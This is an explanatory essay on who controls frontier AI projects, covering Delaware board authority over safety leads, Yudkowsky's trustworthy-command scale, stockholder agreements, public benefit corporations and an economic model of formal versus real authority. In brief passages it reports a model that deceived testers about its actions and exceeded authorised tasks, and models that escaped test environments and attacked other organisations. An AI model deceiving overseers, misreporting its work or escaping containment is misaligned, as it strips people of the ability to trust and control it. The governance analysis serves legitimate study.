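# Who can overrule the safety lead: boards, contracts and control of AI projects

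## What it means for alignment researchers to control an AI project

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems. They employ alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including when the systems are more capable than the developers. Each company's board of directors holds final legal authority and can usually overrule or dismiss these researchers. Control of an AI project is the power to decide what happens when the board and the researchers disagree.

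Suppose a company has trained a new model. Its technical safety lead (the person or small group responsible for judging whether a system is safe to train, use or release) concludes that the company must not release it. The board disagrees and wants to launch next month. Whose decision takes effect depends partly on legal documents that may be years old, and partly on practical facts, such as who holds the passwords and who would resign.

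Disagreements of this kind already exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Staff also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous, and the companies gave a different account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

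### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own a company and ordinarily elect its directors, but the corporate law text at Open Casebook explains that only the board has the authority to manage the business. Directors exercise that authority together, by vote. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day, and the bylaws or the board set their duties. Staff work under the officers. A safety lead is usually a member of staff or at most an officer, so at least one and often two layers of people have authority over the lead.

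Both OpenAI and Anthropic use companies formed in Delaware, the American state whose corporate law many large firms choose. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs its management, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can in most cases remove directors with or without cause. The board ordinarily hires and fires executive officers, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company or, in a nonprofit, for its mission. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can get a vote on its directors by buying shares.

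In Delaware, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, and most attempts to protect safety staff start from that exception. A charter is the company's founding legal document (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation), and it binds the board until it is amended. Founders can use it to create a special class of shares with voting rights out of proportion to their economic value, such as the right to elect certain directors. Under such an arrangement at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Founders can also form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

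OpenAI has a nonprofit above its business, and the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and can require the company to delay or stop a release. Developers also write safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards the results require, and who decides.

### What there is to control

An AI developer's most valuable asset is the file containing its trained model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. The code and know-how are the next most valuable, because a group that has them can train a similar model again. Training takes enormous computing power, so whoever can switch off the machines can stop a project without touching the weights. Whoever controls hiring and dismissal decides who will take part in future arguments.

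Another decision is how to release a model. A company can offer it through its own servers, watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. In an open release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

A right to block release covers only part of what a safety lead might need. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. A safety lead who could veto releases but had no say over training or internal use could not stop the company from building a dangerous system and using it internally.

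### Overrides

An override is a decision by someone with more authority than the safety lead to go ahead despite the lead's objection, or to stop something the lead approved. The board is the highest authority inside a company that can do this, but someone ranked between the board and the safety lead usually can too. Three episodes at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the outcome of a safety objection can vary.

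In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Safety concerns prevailed, but Jain and the company took the same public position, so we can't tell from this episode what would have happened if the board had insisted on a launch.

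Two OpenAI employees had earlier written to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. In this account executives dismissed the warning, so a structure that restrains only the board would not have helped the two employees.

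In the third episode, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, in October. Balesni claimed that the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interest. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The public record does not show who is right. The researchers then published an open letter to the board members, the SSC and two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They could appeal to the people with authority, but they had lost whatever influence their jobs had given them.

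### Yudkowsky's scale of trustworthy command

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets an unusually demanding standard for how much control alignment researchers would need over an AI project. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. He wrote the piece in reply to an AI researcher who asked him in November 2017 what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI is a system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's or broader. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger published the reply nearly unedited in May 2022, after MIRI staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked.

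Trustworthy command is one of the six dimensions. The others are secrecy about research, operational security, commitment to the common good, a proper understanding of alignment, and resources. For command, Yudkowsky described four levels:

- *Token*: legal and pragmatic power is not in the hands of people who oppose the very idea of trying to align AGI, who want "an AGI in every household", or who otherwise reject the easy parts of AGI strategy.
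- *Improving*: under a legal contract, the alignment-aware research group controls the technology and the board does not.
- *Adequate*: everyone in the command structure, including every member of the final governing board, is fully aware of how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board also does not object if the technical leaders keep disk-erasure measures ready in case it suddenly tries to open-source the AI.
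- *Excellent*: no local authority poses a risk of stepping in and undoing the safety measures.

Yudkowsky illustrated the token level with Larry Page and Elon Musk. In his telling, Page, the co-founder of Google, expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was liable to see alignment work as an attempt to keep AI "chained up". Musk, who was on OpenAI's board until February 2018, had apparently wanted as of December 2015 to open-source AI of superhuman ability. A board could go wrong in either way, by failing to grasp why alignment is hard or by being willing to publish the system. These descriptions of Page's and Musk's views come from one critic.

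At the improving level, the board may understand nothing, and the contract bypasses it. At the adequate level, the board regains its authority, provided every member understands the danger and tolerates a safeguard against the board itself. Yudkowsky used "improving" as another word for inadequate, so in his view a contract alone does not make a project safe to join. He had no idea which steps toward the excellent level would not make matters worse. His example of that level was the government of Iceland suddenly understanding the situation and giving a project official approval and security, but he thought trying to arrange this would probably backfire.

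MIRI used the same conditions in a strategy summary it shared in 2017, which Bensinger quoted in the comments under the post. MIRI called a project that met them "operationally adequate" and said none existed at the time.

### Legal and pragmatic control

Yudkowsky asked for a trustworthy chain of command over "legal and pragmatic control" of a project's intellectual property, including a running AGI. He did not define the two terms, but his discussion of Musk makes their meaning fairly clear. Musk was one director and could not outvote the rest, but Yudkowsky wrote that if Musk could in practice sway a majority, then OpenAI did not reach even the token level.

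Legal control is the recognised right to decide, while pragmatic control is the ability to determine what actually happens, regardless of who holds that right. An engineer with administrator access to the weights has considerable pragmatic control but no legal control. A board that approves a launch after reading a two-page summary has legal control but little pragmatic control. Economists make a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions, which often comes from knowing more. Pragmatic control is a little wider because it also includes personal influence and possession of the hardware.

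This distinction may explain why Yudkowsky ranked a contract so low, though he did not state his reasons. A contract can move the legal right to the technology from the board to a research group, but if the board still pays for the group's salaries and rented computers, it has other ways to get what it wants.

### The technical lead's own power

Yudkowsky required more than a well-disposed board. Under the separate heading of alignment mindset, he required that someone on the project be able to originate deep new safety measures, and that this person have technical control or "effectively unlimited political capital". Political capital is the standing a person uses up by insisting on unpopular things. This requirement is meant to get the safety work done, whereas trustworthy command keeps others from undoing it.

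MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to its *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), presents the reasoning in a fictional dialogue about computer security. Amber, who has invested in a company that builds trading drones, suggests that risky new projects should have an adviser who understands security. Coral, a security professional, says this would fail, because an adviser who must argue people into every precaution is like a builder who may touch the bricks only with tweezers. For a secure operating system, she would want three experienced professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Amber then proposes that the investors press for a special adviser who reports to the chief technology officer. Coral rejects this too, because such an outsider "needs to win an argument every time".

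This rests on Coral's claim that nobody can add security to a finished product, and that the whole design has to serve it. She estimates that this adds at least two years or half the development time to a novel system, whichever is shorter. If alignment is similar, a safety lead who can only object at the end is too late, because the choices that mattered were made early. The dialogue argues by analogy and offers no data on AI projects. A board that accepts the argument may also be unable to tell who has the relevant skill if its members lack it themselves.

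### What the standard assumes

This standard is Yudkowsky's own, and it rests on his belief that alignment is extremely hard. In the scenario he considered most likely, a project spends at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough for even the limited task of preventing anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and immediately destroy the world. A single vote for open release would therefore be fatal to everyone. He therefore wanted every director to understand the danger, whereas most companies would settle for a majority.

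Yudkowsky has kept to this view. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that all he asks of alignment is a significant chance of "there being any survivors", and that even this is too difficult at present. He thinks it is possible in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. When asked elsewhere whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said it was technical, and that everybody would still die if the social situation were vastly better. Someone who accepts all his premises should regard good control of a project as necessary but far from sufficient.

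Others expect an easier problem. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable systems looks very difficult for humans. He was less sure that humans would have to solve the full problem, because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work at some point. Yudkowsky replied that people who find alignment easy often have a particular method in mind and have missed one of the basic difficulties.

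A reader who sides with Ngo could relax many of the scale's requirements. If developers can notice and repair most failures, a board needs a majority willing to listen to its experts, and a safety lead needs a budget, the power to delay and a route of appeal. Unlimited political capital would be excessive, and erasure measures might be too. The worry about open release would shrink less, since people can misuse a published model even if it does exactly what its users ask. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations, and the company was still able to shelve a later model. That failure was recoverable, but it does not settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns far more capable systems.

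The opposite worry is that a small technical group that answers to nobody is itself a danger. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, citing their datacenters, models, expertise and influence over users. He also told a podcast that the concentration of power in the industry makes him uncomfortable (Fortune, 2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, went further and argued that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product, even when it decides well.

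## What company law lets a board do to its technical staff

Unless the founders of a Delaware company arrange otherwise, its board can overrule the technical safety lead. Courts seldom review whether the board chose well, and the board can usually replace the lead the same day. Founders can change much of this in advance, but the tools Delaware law gives them work mostly through directors' votes and shares, and a safety lead may have neither.

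### The default rule

The Delaware Code makes it easy for a board to act. Unless the company's own documents set other numbers, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a resolution. The directors can also act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. One director who sides with the safety lead can therefore insist on a meeting, but can't do much more.

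In a typical start-up backed by venture capital, investors take seats on the board and can influence which senior managers the company hires and fires (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

A board may give an officer wide authority, including authority over releases. But under section 122(5) of the Delaware Code, any contract or appointment that empowers an officer to act for the company remains subject to section 141(a), the rule that the board manages the company. If a chief safety officer's contract promises the final word on releases, a court might therefore decide that the board could not give that power away.

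Judges protect the board's decisions through the business judgment rule. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court described it as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A judge does not ask whether the decision was wise unless the person suing rebuts that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome. A board that launched a model over a well-founded objection would usually win in court even if the launch went badly.

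The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the requirement to be informed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), when it found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company in about two hours, without any written study of its value. The legislature soon removed most of the threat of personal liability. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or outside experts, provided the expert was chosen with reasonable care. A board that dislikes its safety lead's report can commission a second one and rely on that, as long as it honestly believes the second expert is competent.

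### How an override proceeds

Suppose a company's safety lead refuses to approve a model. After hearing from the lead and the chief executive, the board votes four to three to launch it. The board instructs the chief executive to release the model by the end of the month, and the chief executive tells the lead to sign the approval form. If an internal policy requires the lead's signature, the board can usually change the policy or appoint someone else to sign.

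The safety lead can comply, resign or refuse. Refusal changes little in law, because the company can dismiss the lead for it. Administrators then withdraw the lead's credentials and give a successor access to the weights, test results and machines, all of which the company owns. A lead who kept the only passwords or left with a copy of the weights would risk a lawsuit and possibly a prosecution. The company can do all this in an afternoon, unless it can't find a competent successor or the lead's colleagues refuse to keep working.

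An employment contract does little to stop a company from dismissing its safety lead. Most American employees work at will, so the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A sought-after researcher can negotiate a fixed term or a large severance payment, but American courts generally award money rather than make an employer and an employee keep working together. If the company dismisses the lead one year into a three-year contract, the lead can claim roughly two years' pay, less whatever a new job pays or could have paid. This is a small expense for a company with a major product to launch, and the launch goes ahead. Some whistleblower statutes let a court order reinstatement, but they cover retaliation for particular kinds of disclosure, and a plain disagreement about risk may fall outside them.

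### Binding the board in advance

Founders can require more than a simple majority for decisions they specify. If a board of five needs four votes to publish a model's weights, two directors who understand the danger can stop it. This helps against the board Yudkowsky feared, one willing to publish the system. It doesn't help when the safety lead needs the board to do something, such as pay for another year of safety work, because two directors can't pass a resolution on their own.

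How a rule can be changed depends on which document contains it. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the board if the charter gives it that power. To amend the charter, the board must propose the change and a majority of the voting shares must normally approve it. If the charter requires a supermajority for a decision, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority.

The charter can also assign the board's powers and duties to other people, under section 141(a). Section 102(d) lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including a determination by "any person or body", as long as the charter clearly states how the determination operates. Under this wording, founders could forbid the company to publish any weights until a named institute had declared in writing that publication was safe. That would give technical people about as strong a veto as ordinary company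 law allows. However, people who take over the board's powers also take over its duties, so investors might sue the institute.

A more modest option is an express prohibition. Most charters allow the company to do anything lawful, "except for express limitations", which could include "the company shall not publish model weights". Even so, under section 124, a forbidden act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A stockholder can ask a court to stop the act, the company can sue the directors responsible, and the attorney general can seek an injunction. A court order against an open release is useful only if it comes before the upload.

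The board can delegate nearly all its management powers to a safety committee, but only directors can be members under section 141(c). A safety lead who is not a director can advise the committee but cannot vote. If the committee exists only because of a board resolution, the board can presumably abolish it with a later one.

Founders may also want to protect directors who listen to the safety lead, because stockholders can ordinarily remove directors without cause. They can divide the board into three classes, with one class elected each year. Stockholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and they need two annual elections to replace a majority. Founders can also create a special share class like the one Anthropic's trustees hold. Only the holders of that class can remove without cause the directors they elect.

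### A founder who can outvote the board

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give one director more votes than another. The best-known AI example involves Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer and the founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that a funding round then under negotiation would give Murati a board vote equal to all the other votes combined, plus one. If the board had four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes and could outvote them all. Wherever the Code refers to a majority of directors, it means a majority of their votes. The extra votes also count in committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

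These terms come from press reports. It is unconfirmed whether the final charter adopted that exact formula and whether it still applies in October 2026.

A weighted vote lasts only as long as its holder remains a director, so a founder also needs enough voting shares to block their own removal. The vote gives the founder the same power whatever they believe about safety, so one who thinks alignment is easy could use it to overrule four worried directors.

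Controlling a board also does not give anyone control over whether researchers stay, as events at Thinking Machines showed in January 2026. At a staff meeting, Murati announced that she had fired her co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Fortune (2026) reported that all three were returning to OpenAI. The departures put in doubt a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation.

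### The Moelis case

Founders sometimes set out their control in a separate contract because they can negotiate it more privately and change it more easily than a charter. A dispute over an investment bank tested how much control such a contract can give them.

Ken Moelis took his bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. He held 96.8 per cent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). Under an agreement with him, the company also needed his approval before taking a number of corporate actions. The board had to recommend his candidates for a majority of the directorships, as Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms* explains. A firefighters' pension fund bought shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023.

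In February 2024 Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, ruled for the fund. He held that several provisions were void because they gave Moelis authority that section 141(a) reserves for the board. But he recognised that the same provisions would have been valid in the company's charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026).

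Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted quickly to preserve them. It passed an amendment in July 2024 that took effect on 1 August (DLA Piper, 2026). The new section 122(18) lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or not to take them without the consent of specified people or bodies. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter.

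Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that the amendment covers older agreements but not lawsuits that were already complete or pending on 1 August 2024. The Moelis case was pending, so it continued under the old law. Some law firms call the amendment not retroactive, which leaves out its effect on older agreements.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the court distinguished void acts, which a company can never lawfully perform and nobody can cure, from voidable acts, which are within the company's power but done in the wrong way. Because Moelis could have had the same rights through the charter, the agreement was at most voidable. Unreasonable delay is a defence to a challenge to a voidable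 act, and the fund had waited about nine years before bringing its challenge. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a).

An AI company could now use section 122(18) to promise a stockholder that it will not publish weights without the consent of a named safety body. That body would not have to own shares, since the statute's list of people whose consent may be required is open-ended. But the company must make the promise to a stockholder in that capacity. A safety lead who owns shares might qualify, while a lead who only draws a salary would have to rely on an employment contract, which is subject to the condition in section 122(5). If the company breaks its promise, the stockholder has the remedies of contract law, which may be limited to money.

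A very small company has an older option, the close corporation, which can have at most 30 stockholders. The holders of a majority of its voting shares can agree to restrict the board's discretion, and someone who owns no shares can be a party to the agreement, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 350*. The stockholders who sign take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control. This could suit a few founders and a safety lead in their first year, but not a company that raises money from many investors.

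### What a purpose clause changes

All these devices determine who votes, whereas a purpose clause affects what the directors should try to achieve. Its effect is strongest in a nonprofit, where giving up revenue to prevent a dangerous release may be part of the directors' job.

The wording of a company's legal purpose matters because directors can cite it to justify their decisions. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, described OpenAI's founding documents in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. The legal purpose in its Delaware certificate was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The certificate also stated that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would seek to open source it for the public benefit "when applicable". The language about benefiting humanity without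 a need for financial return came from a registration with California's attorney general, and Chan Loui thought it sounded more aspirational. A director who wanted to publish a dangerous model could therefore have cited the purpose in the certificate.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code do not rank the three. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

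An imaginary company with a similar purpose finds that its new model gives substantial help with an attack on a computer network in 3 of 100 test runs, and the safety lead asks for a six-month delay. The board could agree because the public would bear the harm of an attack and responsible development is part of the company's purpose, even though investors would lose six months of revenue. It could instead launch next week with extra monitoring, arguing that the model also helps defenders, that revenue pays for safety research and that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the customers. Anthropic's founders hold a general view that would support such an argument. According to Morley and his co-authors, who helped design the company's trust as outside counsel, the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commerce.

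Both decisions would be lawful. Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties if they are informed and disinterested, and if the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The clause therefore mainly protects directors. It lets a cautious board give up profit with less fear of its own stockholders, but gives nearly as much protection to a board that wants to move quickly. A charter can favor caution further, as OpenAI's does by requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

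Few people can take a PBC board to court over the balance. Its directors owe the public no duty because of the company's purpose, so someone harmed by a release cannot sue for breach of such a duty. Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. According to Open Casebook, ordinary derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf, have no such minimum. At Thinking Machines' valuation of $12 billion in early 2026, 2 per cent would have been worth about $240 million. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent, so a listing would let far more people sue a large AI company over its purpose.

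Even a successful suit might not cost the directors anything. Unless the charter provides otherwise, section 365(c) prevents a failure to balance the required interests from counting as bad faith or disloyalty when the director had no conflict of interest, so a standard liability waiver covers it. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. It can also drop its public benefit purpose by amending the charter.

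### The duty to monitor serious risks

Directors can be liable for failing to pay attention to what their company is doing. The duty comes from a 1996 Chancery decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their notice. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed to do this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

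In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for failed oversight only if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both failures amount to bad faith, so a liability waiver in the company's charter does not protect the directors. Most claims fail before trial because the plaintiff must allege specific facts suggesting that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

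In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim against directors of Blue Bell Creameries survived after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. It survived because the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although ice cream was the company's whole business. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. But in 2022 the court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to reach its customers. It noted that successful claims had generally involved companies that broke the law, and poor cybersecurity was not in itself illegal.

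AI misbehaviour could fall on either side of that line. At a company whose main business is frontier AI, model safety looks much like food safety at an ice-cream maker, so a board with no way of hearing about dangerous test results is taking a legal risk. A written warning from the safety lead increases that risk, because a plaintiff can later use it to show what the directors knew. But a board that hears the warning, discusses it properly and launches anyway has probably done what *Caremark* requires. Any damages would go to the company, and only after the harm had happened.

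The safety lead can also owe this duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems within their own areas. A chief safety officer who deliberately concealed a warning could therefore be liable.

### Whether a purpose clause can restrain an AI company

Legal scholars disagree about what these arrangements achieve. Much of the argument starts from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few votes won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and takes the money. Boards that want to keep control become more ruthless before any bidder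 appears. Hart and Zingales suggested charter provisions, unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted this remedy without addressing the groups most likely to push them toward profit. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, are employees paid partly in shares and the large technology firms that supply money and computing power. They all gain if the company's value rises. A purpose clause protects directors from stockholders' lawsuits, but not from threats by staff to leave or by suppliers to withdraw. The chapter predicts that both companies will drift toward maximising profit.

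Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, similarly argued that a company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize these structures from the opposite side, objecting that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier company with guardians of this kind, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when it belonged to Unilever. In their account, its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI developers, but their point about accountability still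 applies to any safety panel with a veto, because someone has to be able to correct the panel when it is wrong.

The two criticisms are compatible. Guardians could be too weak to resist steady commercial pressure and still be able to do great damage in a crisis.

Purpose clauses have more modest benefits. They protect a board that already wants to be careful, and they give outsiders with legal standing something to enforce. Gadinis (2026) argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that corporate law already regulates AI. He cites the litigation between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which the two founders fought over the future of AI through the law of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control. But such a lawsuit takes years, and a safety lead who objects to a launch next month needs an answer much sooner.

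Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee. Some directors would then have to take responsibility for safety, even on boards that had never considered it. But under the current section 141(c), only directors could sit on the committee, so the people who choose the board would still choose who judges the safety lead's objections.

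## What a board has to know before it can judge a safety objection

A board with the legal right to overrule its safety lead may still follow the lead's advice, because the directors can't tell whether another choice would be better. For the same reason, they may follow a chief executive who wants to launch. Economists have modelled this gap between formal and real authority, and their models help predict when a board will overrule its experts.

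### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates the options. One of its examples is a board of directors and its managers. At an AI company, the superior could be the board and the subordinate the safety lead.

They face several options that look identical until someone investigates. In the simplest version of the model, one option is best for the board and brings it a gain of B, and one is best for the lead and brings the lead a gain of b. These may be the same option. If they differ, neither side gains anything from the other's favourite. All the remaining options are harmful, so nobody chooses blindly, and doing nothing brings both sides zero. The outcome depends on three probabilities:

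- E is the probability that the board learns what each option would bring.
- e is the probability that the lead learns this.
- a is the probability that the same option is best for both.

After both have investigated, the lead recommends an option and the board decides. If the board has learned the payoffs, it chooses its own favourite, whatever the lead recommends. Otherwise it approves the recommendation, which may also be the board's favourite and is at worst as good as doing nothing. The lead then has real authority, although the board still has formal authority. If neither side has learned anything, the board takes no action.

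The board therefore overrides the lead only when both know the payoffs and want different things, which happens with probability E × e × (1 − a). If E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and a is 0.5, the result is 0.08, or 8 decisions in 100. In another 64, the board knows too little and approves what the lead recommends, and in 16 neither knows enough to act. In the remaining 12, the board makes its own choice without overriding the lead, who either agrees or doesn't know the payoffs.

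With these numbers, a lead who has no legal power gets their preferred option in 74 of 100 decisions. But the 8 overrides could include the launches that matter most. In the model, the board investigates harder when it has more at stake and when its interests match the lead's less often. A disputed launch worth billions of dollars may well meet both conditions.

### What the board loses by keeping the last word

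When the board keeps the right to decide, the two sides can expect these payoffs:

- Board: E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B − C(E)
- Lead: E × a × b + (1 − E) × e × b − c(e)

C(E) and c(e) are the costs of investigating. The first term in each equation covers cases where the board learns the payoffs and picks its favourite, which also suits the lead with probability a. The second covers cases where the board relies on an informed lead, whose favourite suits the board with probability a.

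The lead's findings affect the decision only when the board hasn't reached its own conclusion, so an extra unit of e is worth (1 − E) × b to the lead, or 0.8b in the example. If the board gave the lead the final say, the findings would also count when the lead and the board disagreed, and an extra unit would be worth (1 − aE) × b, or 0.9b. A lead who expects the board to make up its own mind therefore has less reason to spend three months on a difficult test.

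A board can sometimes do better by letting the safety lead make the final decision, but only if their interests are close enough. Suppose this authority makes the lead work harder, raising e from 0.8 to 0.9, while E stays at 0.2. Leaving out the costs of investigating, the board's expected gain rises from 0.712B to 0.74B if it and the lead want the same option 80 per cent of the time. If they agree only half the time, its gain falls from 0.52B to 0.47B.

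In the model, subordinates also have a reason to keep the board ignorant. Suppose a subordinate has early information that would make it easier for the board to investigate. The subordinate can expect a × b if the board learns the payoffs and e × b if it doesn't. With a at 0.5 and e at 0.8, the subordinate does better by saying nothing. This applies equally to a chief executive who wants to launch and a safety lead who wants to delay. In the basic model, a subordinate who has the final say always benefits from a better-informed board, because the board can help but can't interfere.

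Lack of time has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole showed that a superior investigates less when a decision is urgent, and so is more likely to approve the proposal. They noted that directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. A board that hears of a safety dispute two days before a launch is in much the same position. Adding directors may not help, because each can leave the reading to the others. In the model, a larger group is often less informed as a whole, though the result depends on how quickly investigating gets harder as a director does more of it.

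### When two experts disagree

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed board approves a proposal because the only alternative is to do nothing. If the chief executive proposes a release and the safety lead objects, the board must decide whom to believe. The model has no second adviser, so the following example extends it, using invented numbers.

Suppose one new AI system in ten is too dangerous to release. The safety lead objects to 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and 30 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 systems, the lead objects to 9 dangerous ones and 27 safe ones, so a system the lead objects to has a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. A board that knows these rates should hold the system back if a dangerous release would cost more than three times what a safe one would earn.

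Now suppose the chief executive has told the directors that the lead objects to everything. If they believe this, they learn nothing from the objection and still put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. They then launch unless the loss would be more than nine times the gain. If the loss would be five times the gain, they launch because they believed the chief executive about the lead, without having learned anything about the system.

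The chief executive often has other advantages, such as deciding when the board discusses a launch and which papers it reads beforehand. The directors' ignorance therefore tends to help whoever sets the agenda, but how much it helps depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If staff can launch unless the board stops them, directors who put off the question because they are confused let the launch go ahead. Their confusion helps the safety lead instead if every launch needs a vote in favour and they won't approve what they don't understand.

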